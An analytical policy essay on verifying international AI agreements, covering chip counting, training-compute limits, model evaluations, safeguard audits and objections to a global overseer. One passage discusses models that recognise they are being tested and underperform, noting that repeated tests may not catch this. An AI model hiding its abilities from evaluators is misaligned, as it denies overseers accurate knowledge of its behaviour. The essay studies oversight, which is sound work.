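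Inspectors also need evidence they can recognise. A sample can reveal a nerve agent, and an auditor can count qualified aviation inspectors, but a clean fermenter is little evidence that nobody has used it to make biological weapons. Rules are also harder to enforce against powerful countries. All three regimes with checks apply to the United States, but American law allows the president to refuse chemical inspectors, and foreign banks can't afford to turn away American customers.

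| | Chemical weapons | Aviation | Money laundering | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces checks | Governments and private plants | National aviation authorities | Governments and their regulators | Nobody |
| Method | Declarations, visits and samples | Audits with a published score | Review by officials from other countries | Yearly reports that nobody verifies |
| Result of failing | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN | Other countries restrict flights | Public listing; banks become wary | Complaint to the Security Council |
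| Record | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria hid weapons for years | Weak authorities reformed; audits did not catch the 737 MAX's flaws | Laws improved faster than results | Soviet programme continued for years |
| Can checkers recognise a breach? | Usually, if they reach the site | Yes, in an authority's work; less so in a single aircraft | Partly | Rarely |
| Does failure cost money without a joint decision? | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No |
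| Do the strongest states face real pressure? | Some; the US president can refuse an inspection | Some; others can ground their planes | Little | None |

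## What could inspectors establish about an AI company's work?

Inspectors at an AI company could answer some questions within a day but might never answer others. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is broadly true of a company's hardware but much less true of its models and research.

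The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four sources of evidence: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms built into hardware, and employees who can speak safely. It adds that researchers can't yet reliably verify a model's inner workings, so inspectors have to rely on the model's behavior and what surrounds it.

Here are six claims that Acme, the invented company, might make, starting with the easiest to check:

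| Claim | Main methods | Ready today? | What Acme reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre exists | Satellite images, electricity records | Yes, above about 10 MW | Almost nothing new |
| It holds the declared chips | Counts on site, a chip registry | Counts yes, a registry fairly soon | The number, type and location of its chips |
| A training run stayed under a limit | Billing records, power meters, records signed by the chip | Rough estimates yes, signed records no | The size and timing of its training |
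| A model was tested as stated | Outsiders repeat the test | Yes, if Acme cooperates | An unreleased model |
| Safeguards were in force | Logs, trial attacks, resident inspectors | Partly | Customers' conversations, security arrangements |
| Forbidden research did not take place | Whistleblowers, interviews, code review | Only as a chance of catching it | Code, plans and staff communications |

Many of the judgements about readiness come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they admit.

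### A data centre exists

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that satellites can reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 advanced chips. A site of that size draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the test the paper relies on, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four misses in one study are weak evidence for such a precise threshold, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

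Smaller data centres are hard to identify from outside. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with an ordinary exterior. Electricity records help a little, because data centres draw steady power day and night and most businesses don't. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

Inspectors can use satellites without the host country's permission, which is a great advantage. Satellite images also don't expose Acme's secrets, because they show a building and its cooling but not who is using the chips or what for.

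These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a government tried to hide it, although the larger site would be hard to conceal.

### It holds the declared chips

Counting chips in a known building requires no new technology, only permission to enter. Acme would hand over a list of serial numbers and the inspectors would choose some at random. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, checking 300 of them would give

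1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

as the chance of finding at least one gap. A small team could do this in a day or two, even in a building with 100,000 chips.

The count shows that the listed chips are there, but to establish that Acme has no others, inspectors would need a registry that tracks every advanced chip from the factory onwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that a registry would need engineering work but no fundamental research, because so few companies make these chips.

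The harder part is finding the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house just 15% of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large sites. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for, and a registry started now would be missing them.

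A chip's response time can also help to show where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must have come from within 600 km of the server. By one estimate, a system with a few dozen servers around the world would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The United States may introduce something like this on its own. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. An international registry could build on such a system, but countries that import chips may object to hardware that reports its location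 to the US government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location and capacity can reveal strategic information.

Paper records can cover sites that satellites are likely to miss. According to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, a planned American rule would require export licences for chips going to certain foreign data centres that have the capacity of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s and could serve Chinese companies. To monitor centres that small, the US government would depend largely on what exporters and operators told it.

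### A training run stayed under a limit

Suppose Acme trains a model on 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Acme gets 40% of that. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the European Union's threshold, then takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

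At 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 150 MW for almost five months. That is roughly what 125,000 American homes use, so Acme would have trouble hiding it.

If Acme rents the chips, the company that owns them already keeps the records inspectors need. Its bills would show about 347 million chip-hours. Inspectors would multiply these by the chip's speed and by the share of that speed Acme used. The share is the hardest part to know. If inspectors could only narrow it to between 30% and 50%, their estimate would run from 3.75 × 10²⁶ to 6.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be enough to show that Acme broke a limit of 10²⁶, but not whether it stayed below 5 × 10²⁶. Billing records also don't cover data centres that Acme owns, and one provider's records don't show what Acme rented elsewhere.

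A chip could instead count its own operations and sign the record, which means attaching a code that only that chip can produce and that outsiders can check. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to provide evidence that a rival government would trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough data centres to have the new chips. This approach is one of the least ready, but it protects secrets best because signed totals would reveal very little about Acme's methods.

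Another approach would let inspectors check a sample of the training itself:

1. During training, Acme regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and notes which data it used next.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Inspectors later pick a stretch between two copies and run it again.
4. If the result matches the second copy, that stretch of training probably happened as Acme said.

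Step three exposes Acme's data and model, so the rerun might have to happen in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Researchers haven't yet shown that such checks are secure, or practical for the largest runs.

Inspectors may also be able to tell what a chip is doing from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a sensor clamped to a chip's power supply recorded the current during permitted work. A program trained only on such recordings then caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needed no access to Acme's code or data. But the test used a single chip running a very small model, and the method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. One false alarm is also too few to estimate a rate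 from. If that rate held, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings before acting on any of them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording, at the data centre's external link, all the data that passes between a group of chips and the outside world, so inspectors would not have to trust the chips. The field is still small. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a handful of engineers working on the technology.

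A complete shutdown is much easier to verify than a limit. If Acme agrees to switch off a data centre, inspectors can confirm it by checking the power supply. But the pauses that AI companies have said they might accept would stop only training, and the companies would keep serving customers from the same buildings. To verify such a pause, inspectors would need a reliable way to tell training from other work, so a result like Kimpson's is more important than its size suggests.

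### How low a limit can go

The same arithmetic shows why very low limits are so hard to police. This table gives the time each run would take on the same kind of chip:

| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips (1.5 MW) | 10,000 chips (15 MW) | 100,000 chips (150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

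A site just under 10 MW would hold about 6,700 of these chips and could perform roughly 8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If each chip used 1 kW, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, the site could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶. Satellites could therefore help to police a limit of around 10²⁶ operations, unless a government made a great effort to disguise a large site. They would be of little use for a limit of 10²⁴, because a thousand chips drawing 1.5 MW could exceed it in a month, and the larger site could exceed it about 80 times a year.

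The proposals vary widely on this point. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten review, two would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and one, a draft treaty, above 10²⁴. The other four give no number. In an earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found suggested thresholds for oversight as low as 10²¹ FLOP, which eight chips could reach in under four days.

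A low limit could still be enforced, but inspectors would have to rely less on satellites and more on registries, informants and visits. It would also subject many more organisations, most of them harmless, to checks.

Better algorithms keep pushing the limit down. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. After *n* halvings it takes

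5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2ⁿ

If the compute needed halves every eight months, it will fall to 8 × 10²⁵ in 21 months, about what the site just under 10 MW could perform, and to 10²⁴ in six years. Across the range of estimated halving times, the first fall would take between one and three years. One proposed treaty would have its members meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. Over a year, at the eight-month rate, the compute needed would fall by almost two-thirds.

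The erosion may be slower for small secret projects. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that the benefit of several major improvements depends on the scale of training, so a small project might gain less from them. But a limit on training misses much of what developers do afterwards. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and a model can also do better by spending longer on each answer.

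A limit near the frontier would therefore be fairly easy to verify for a couple of years. After that, governments would have to lower it and accept much more intrusive checks, unless they had used the time to find something better to measure.

### A model was tested as stated

Outside evaluators can already repeat a company's tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute does with new models. They still have to establish that the company released the same model they tested. One way is to compare a digital fingerprint of the file they tested with that of the file the company runs for customers. This requires access to the company's servers or hardware that can produce verifiable evidence of what it is running.

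The biggest drawback for Acme is that outsiders handle an unreleased model. The newest chips can partly solve this with confidential computing, which seals off a calculation even from the machine's owner. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, Acme and the evaluators would first agree on the test program. Acme would then load its model, the evaluators would enter their questions, and both would see only the score. The board doubts that this would keep secrets safe from every government.

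Inspectors may learn little about a model's danger even from an honest score. Scholefield and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help an amateur make a weapon, but one that can answer them won't necessarily be able to help either.

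The first half of Righetti's argument assumes that the model performed as well as it could, but a model may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested. Scher notes that no current evaluation techniques are robust to such models.

Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem. If the model detects Acme's test, it will probably detect the inspectors' version too, and the two scores will agree. The inspectors would correctly confirm that Acme had reported its result honestly, but everyone would still be wrong about how the model normally behaves. Evaluators with access to a company's internal records can at least compare the test results with the model's behaviour in everyday work, which is a good argument for giving them that access.

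An agreement can therefore require companies to run a particular test and have inspectors verify that they did. But inspectors can't be expected to certify that a model is safe, and Britain's institute has said that its own evaluations can't do this.

### Safeguards were in force

Unlike a test, which Acme can run once, its safeguards have to work every day. They include filters that block dangerous requests and sandboxes for trying out new models. On a visit, inspectors could check how Acme had set these up and read the logs from earlier weeks. They could also try to get past the public product's filters without warning, as any customer could. These tests would show whether the filters worked on those days, and the logs, if complete, would cover the days in between.

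It is hard to prove that checks cover all of a company's AI use. Scher notes that many AI companies already scan users' conversations for forbidden uses. They could easily add another forbidden subject, but it would be much harder to show outsiders that the scan covers every conversation on every chip. A customer's trial attack provides no evidence about models that Acme uses only internally, and the break-ins of 2026 began with internal models.

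Resident inspectors would help, because someone who works in the building every day learns the routine and notices when a control is off, which a visitor with a checklist may miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so covering ten frontier companies would take about fifty, and finding enough people with the right skills would be harder than paying them.

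These checks also expose more sensitive information than the earlier ones. The logs contain customers' private conversations, and a description of Acme's defences would help an attacker.

### Forbidden research did not take place

Some proposals would ban certain kinds of AI research as well as large training runs, because research weakens the compute limits over time. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help to verify such a ban. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, but he is frank about how difficult verification would be.

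AI experiments can require very few chips. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations had required fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. At 1.5 kW each, eight chips draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small in the world.

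People are easier to find than small clusters. Scher estimates that between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of researchers matter to the frontier, and thinks that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to uncover a secret project. A rough calculation shows why. If each person on a project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

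1 − 0.98ᴺ

where *N* is the number of people. With 50 people it is about 64% a year, and with five it is about 10%. The 2% is invented, and governments could raise the real figure by protecting and rewarding informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people who report on their own government, Scher suggests asylum for them and their families.

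This method will weaken if AI systems take over the research, because a project that needs five people instead of 50 has fewer potential informants, and a fully automated one has hardly any.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and, with a warrant, search offices and computers. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants. At known companies, an AI program could read the code and report only whether it had found forbidden work. That would protect the company's secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked the program and that it had read all the code.

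The most promising time to check for secret research is when a developer tries to use its results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so the developer eventually needs a large run to test them. If inspectors monitor the largest data centres, they can review the code of large runs there for unfamiliar methods. A model that improves without an obvious reason would be another warning sign. Neither check would prove that no forbidden research took place, but together they would make it harder for developers to benefit from such research.

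Inspectors' powers could seriously harm people who had done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Innocent researchers would also face interviews and monitoring software on their computers, and much of the forbidden activity would consist of writing and thinking.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on a similar problem in the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Neither side gave way, and that summer they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could largely detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all the later tests were underground. An AI agreement that limited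 large training runs but not research would likewise be easier to verify than one that covered both, but research would continue to reduce the size of the training run needed to produce a dangerous model.

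## Could an international overseer do more harm than good?

Some people accept that frontier AI is dangerous but think an international body with power over it would be worse. Even supporters of strict oversight concede part of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, but admit that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI, could expose sensitive information and would make some forms of authoritarian misuse possible. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is riskier, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

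Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that national laws would reduce it just as well, could agree with them about the drawbacks and still reject the treaty.

### A body that can stop anyone

To halt AI development everywhere, governments would have to know where the world's advanced chips are and be able to shut them down. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that this would lead to a world state. Deseret News (2025) quotes him on people who want "global compute governance" and a single government that would "log every single keystroke". In a July 2026 essay, he and a co-author describe the Antichrist as an administrator who gains power by promising safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, replies that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, and that the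 argument ends the debate because nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist.

The worry doesn't depend on Thiel's theology or investments. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that enforcing a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers how governments might carry out a long moratorium, also calls centralised control of computing a major authoritarian risk. It lists how to avoid that risk as an open question.

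The necessary powers would also tend to grow. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored sites. They assume that algorithms improve threefold each year, so to keep up, the limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They don't want inspectors monitoring home computers, so they propose to restrict research as well. Governments would then have to keep track of researchers.

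China would help direct any such body, since a halt to AI development would fail without it. Several governments have misused Interpol, the international police organisation, by having it circulate wanted notices for critics abroad. China had a notice out for the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa for years before Interpol deleted it in 2018. A treaty that made some AI research a crime could give such governments a new pretext for pursuing their critics.

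Interpol limits the harm it can do by leaving arrests to each country. An AI body could likewise report violations and leave enforcement to its members, although this would make it slower and easier to ignore. A joint project to build AI would be harder to contain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any single member.

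Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. But if it is decades away, people would live under the new controls for a long time before getting the benefit. The reply also compares the treaty only with the current race, not with a weaker international body.

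Critics sometimes exaggerate what oversight requires. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warns that an agency would let governments monitor AI users and punish unapproved uses. Inspectors can count chips without reading anybody's conversations, though they may need to read some to check a company's safeguards. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz dismisses talk of a surveillance state as nonsense because many industries are already subject to similar enforcement. He was defending export controls on chips, and his argument is less convincing when applied to limits on research.

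### What inspectors could take home

In the 1990s, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. In January 1999, American officials admitted that spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. The UN replaced the mission later that year.

AI inspections would be a more tempting target for spies than nuclear inspections, because a spy could leave with a copy of the model itself, whereas one who photographs a centrifuge still has to build it. Managed access, which lets chemical plants cover up sensitive equipment during inspections, helps less when the secret is the model that inspectors have come to test.

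Checks built into chips would reveal much less, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first. The risk of leaks would therefore be greatest in the early years, when the governments involved would trust each other least.

### Honest countries that fall behind

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. He has warned that such regulation could hold the country back in its race with China, according to "US opposes globalist regulation of AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

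A country that obeys a limit could certainly lose its lead to one that cheats. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. Suppose the United States stops and China secretly continues at a fraction *f* of its normal speed. China would catch up after

7 ÷ *f* months

At half speed this would take 14 months, and at one-tenth speed almost six years. Inspectors therefore only have to keep cheating slow enough for other countries to notice and respond, not prevent all of it.

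This calculation optimistically assumes steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. A small secret team that made a similar discovery could close the gap without a large data centre. The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that a government can cheat for many years when nobody inspects it.

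Refusing an agreement also has dangers. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that if the United States came close to neutralising China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. Ord also thinks people dismiss verification too quickly. His argument supports not racing more than it supports trusting any particular treaty.

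The objection is much weaker against a body that only checks safety tests. Such checks might delay a release by a few weeks while the company kept developing its next model.

### Who would run it

Governments choose their own delegates to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. InfluenceMap, a research group, reported in 2017 that 31% of the countries at one of the agency's environment meetings had business representatives in their delegations. AI companies could gain similar influence over an international overseer, especially if it had to rely on their experts and tests.

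AI companies already have good access to the UN. When the Security Council discussed AI in September, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker, apart from member states, from outside the industry, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. McNeil (2026) adds in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's plans to spread AI to poorer countries depend on private investment and expertise. The UN may hesitate to confront companies whose money it needs. In NUS's *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, two people who were involved in the UN's AI advisory body say that companies should be heard but "should not set the terms on which humanity is governed".

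Powerful states could also capture the body. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the executive council would begin with only the United States and China, so that few governments have to approve changes and the rules can adapt quickly. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but two governments could rewrite the rules for every other country. Scientific bodies face a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that they lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with independence.

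Compulsory contributions from members would reduce an international overseer's need for company money, and waiting periods could stop inspectors from moving straight into jobs at the companies they inspected. Keeping oversight national would not solve the problem of capture by companies. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the White House accord names no public authority to receive the audit reports. Even a partly captured international body might be more independent than the accord's arrangement.

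### False assurance

In September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at a garment factory in Karachi. Weeks earlier, private auditors had certified that the factory met an international standard for working conditions, including safety.

A weak check can do harm if it replaces a better one. Suppose ten new models are dangerous. A national regulator would catch five and a weak international body would catch three. If they check independently, three or four dangerous models get through. If the regulator relies on the international certificate and stops checking, seven get through, two more than if the international body had never existed.

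An international body may well be weak. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University paper, says that the UN has limited technical capacity in this field and should build consensus around norms rather than regulate. The Conversation's *An international body will need to oversee AI regulation* points to the paralysis of the Security Council and the breakdown of the World Trade Organization's appeals body. A government that doesn't want to regulate its companies could also say, as an excuse, that the UN is handling it.

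The body could reduce this risk by certifying only what it had checked. "The declared chips were present" is a much safer statement than "this model is safe", though ministers and journalists may not distinguish between the two. If the body also reviewed national regulators, governments would find it harder to use it as an excuse, because it would report what each regulator had failed to do.

### Developers and countries shut out

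A limit on training would favour developers that had already trained their models. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but letting people keep using existing models. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that much computation. India or Brazil would not be allowed to train its own model on that scale, while American and Chinese companies could keep selling their existing ones.

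Poorer countries would lose even more from limits on open-weight models, which let them adapt models that others have paid to train. Public cloud providers rent out AI chips in only 30 countries, according to the count Gomes cites. A government that could neither train nor download a model would have to rent one and often send its data abroad.

Gomes argues that restrictions push AI use out of sight, citing a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. This is weak evidence about how countries would respond to a treaty. His technical point is more persuasive. Researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, using the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. A ban on downloading models would not have prevented this. Still, OpenAI can suspend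 a customer who abuses its service, whereas a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Some proposals could soften these effects. Scher and colleagues would offer members access to computing for permitted uses. Gomes wants development banks to help pay for chips with built-in checks, and regional bodies such as the African Union to verify compliance. This could give poorer countries more computing and more say over the rules, but checks on data-centre chips would not cover a small model running on a laptop.

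### Treaties that are hard to leave or change

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. An AI pause might also become permanent, because nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe.

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people can die because superintelligence is delayed. He considers only people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or roughly 7% over ten years. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, then by a rough calculation a ten-year delay would benefit people alive today only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 7 percentage points or so. This assumes a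 great deal about what superintelligence could do, and counting future generations would favour a longer wait. Still, the possibility of preventing those deaths gives even supporters of a pause a reason to want a way to end it.

Finke surveyed treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer and found none that sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most set out only how long the treaty lasts or how a member can leave. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state generally can't withdraw under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties unless all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

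A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, it removes an essential basis for their consent, and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke suggests that a realistic chance of an outsider overtaking the members might qualify. But that would be hard to call unforeseen, since opponents of AI treaties often warn about it.

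For a treaty that limits training compute, Finke recommends the following:

- The agreement runs for five years.
- A new organisation uses that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. They must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society.
- If members can't agree on the conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A member can leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

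The notice period is short because the quickest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. With a longer period, members might still be waiting to leave when an outsider finished building one.

These rules would make a permanent pause less likely but also make it easier for the agreement to collapse. Finke notes that a fixed end date lets developers prepare to speed up again, and that the renewal vote would attract lobbying. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, could be extended by at most five years and has now expired.

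Changing a treaty's rules can be easier than leaving it. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members who can't reach consensus can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The new limits then bind all members without a new treaty. An AI agreement could let members adjust its compute threshold in the same way, but the United States and China would have to accept that others might outvote them. Governments could also prepare without setting a limit yet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that they take fairly cheap steps now so that they can still restrict AI later.

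### Which objections apply to which body

| Objection | Which bodies it counts against | Can design reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | Any | Partly, if certificates are narrow and national checks continue |
| Capture | Any | Partly, through independent funding and staffing rules |
| Leaks of secrets | Those that inspect | Partly now, more as chips gain built-in checks |
| Concentration of power | Mainly those that can forbid development | Partly, if members keep control of enforcement |
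| Loss of a lead | Those that limit development | Only as far as inspectors can detect cheating |
| Shutting out open-weight models and poorer countries | Those that limit training or release | Partly, by sharing access to computing |
| Difficulty of leaving or amending | Mainly those with binding limits | Largely, through review dates, exit clauses and adjustable thresholds |

An office that only collected incident reports would avoid most of these problems, but it would be the most likely to give false assurance. Inspectors would make its findings more reliable but increase the risk of leaks. The power to forbid development raises the most serious objections, and of these, the concentration of power is the hardest to reduce through design. A determined government can ignore a halt that members can refuse to enforce, but requiring members to enforce it gives the body the kind of power its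 critics fear.

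## Which international bodies have been proposed, and would the United States and China accept one?

Few of the international bodies proposed for AI would have their own inspectors. Most would collect evidence, write standards or bring governments together, and governments would still have to deal with the companies.

Ho and colleagues describe four kinds of body:

- An expert commission would establish what scientists agree on about the risks and benefits of advanced AI.
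- A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A partnership of governments and companies would spread access to advanced AI, especially in poorer countries.
- A joint research project would give safety researchers the models and computing power they need.

Only the governance organisation would check anyone.

Two newer proposals would let an international body stop a company from training a model. Scher and colleagues would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which a company could train above a compute threshold only if auditors found the risks acceptable. A network of AI security institutes would audit the company's models, its protection against theft and its management, and could order it to pause.

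The proposals of autumn 2026 are more modest. The leaders behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models want UN member states to explore a new institution. The roughly 400 scientists who wrote in October want a body for containment standards and incident reports. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) proposes connecting many national and regional institutes instead.

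| Proposal | Who faces checks | On what | Who checks | Sanction | Indispensable members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission, access partnership or research project (Ho and colleagues) | Nobody | – | – | None | None for the commission; countries with frontier developers for the other two |
| Governance organisation (Ho and colleagues) | States, possibly companies | International standards | The organisation or national regulators | Not fixed | United States and China, if it is to cover the frontier |
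| Treaty to halt development (Scher and colleagues) | States, data centres, researchers | Chips, training runs, some research | International inspectors, helped by intelligence services | Measures by other members | United States and China |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Companies above a compute threshold | Models, security, management | Network of AI security institutes | Order to pause | United States and China |
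| Institution in the Call | Not specified | Standards, capability thresholds | Not specified | None named | None to found it; United States and China to make it effective |
| Containment body (400 scientists) | Developers and testers of AI that can hack | Isolation of models, incident reports | Independent overseers | None named | Countries where the tests take place, above all the United States |
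| Network of institutes (Komaitis) | Companies | Models, incidents, companies' claims | National and regional institutes | Left to national law | None, but institutes need access to models |

OpenAI suggested another variant in May 2026, a US-led body that would include China. Those two members would cover nearly all frontier development, but China would have to accept checks from a body led by its main competitor. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both countries a seat on the executive council from the start.

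The more power an international body has to stop AI development, the more it depends on the participation of the United States and China. An expert commission can do useful work without either country. A treaty that limits training would be very hard to sustain if one of them stayed out, because the other would be limiting its own training while its rival did not.

### What the Call's signatories want

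Reports give different numbers of signatories for the Call because leaders kept joining it. The text that Finland's president published on 21 September lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) A day later, 21 countries had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and by mid-October Komaitis put the number at more than 30. In November, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave the total as 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

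The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by 22 September.

These leaders ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution, but none of them has agreed to create one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. The institution would "enable verification", which could mean sending inspectors or only publishing a method for national authorities to use. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the nuclear agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That suggests inspectors, but the Call doesn't mention any.

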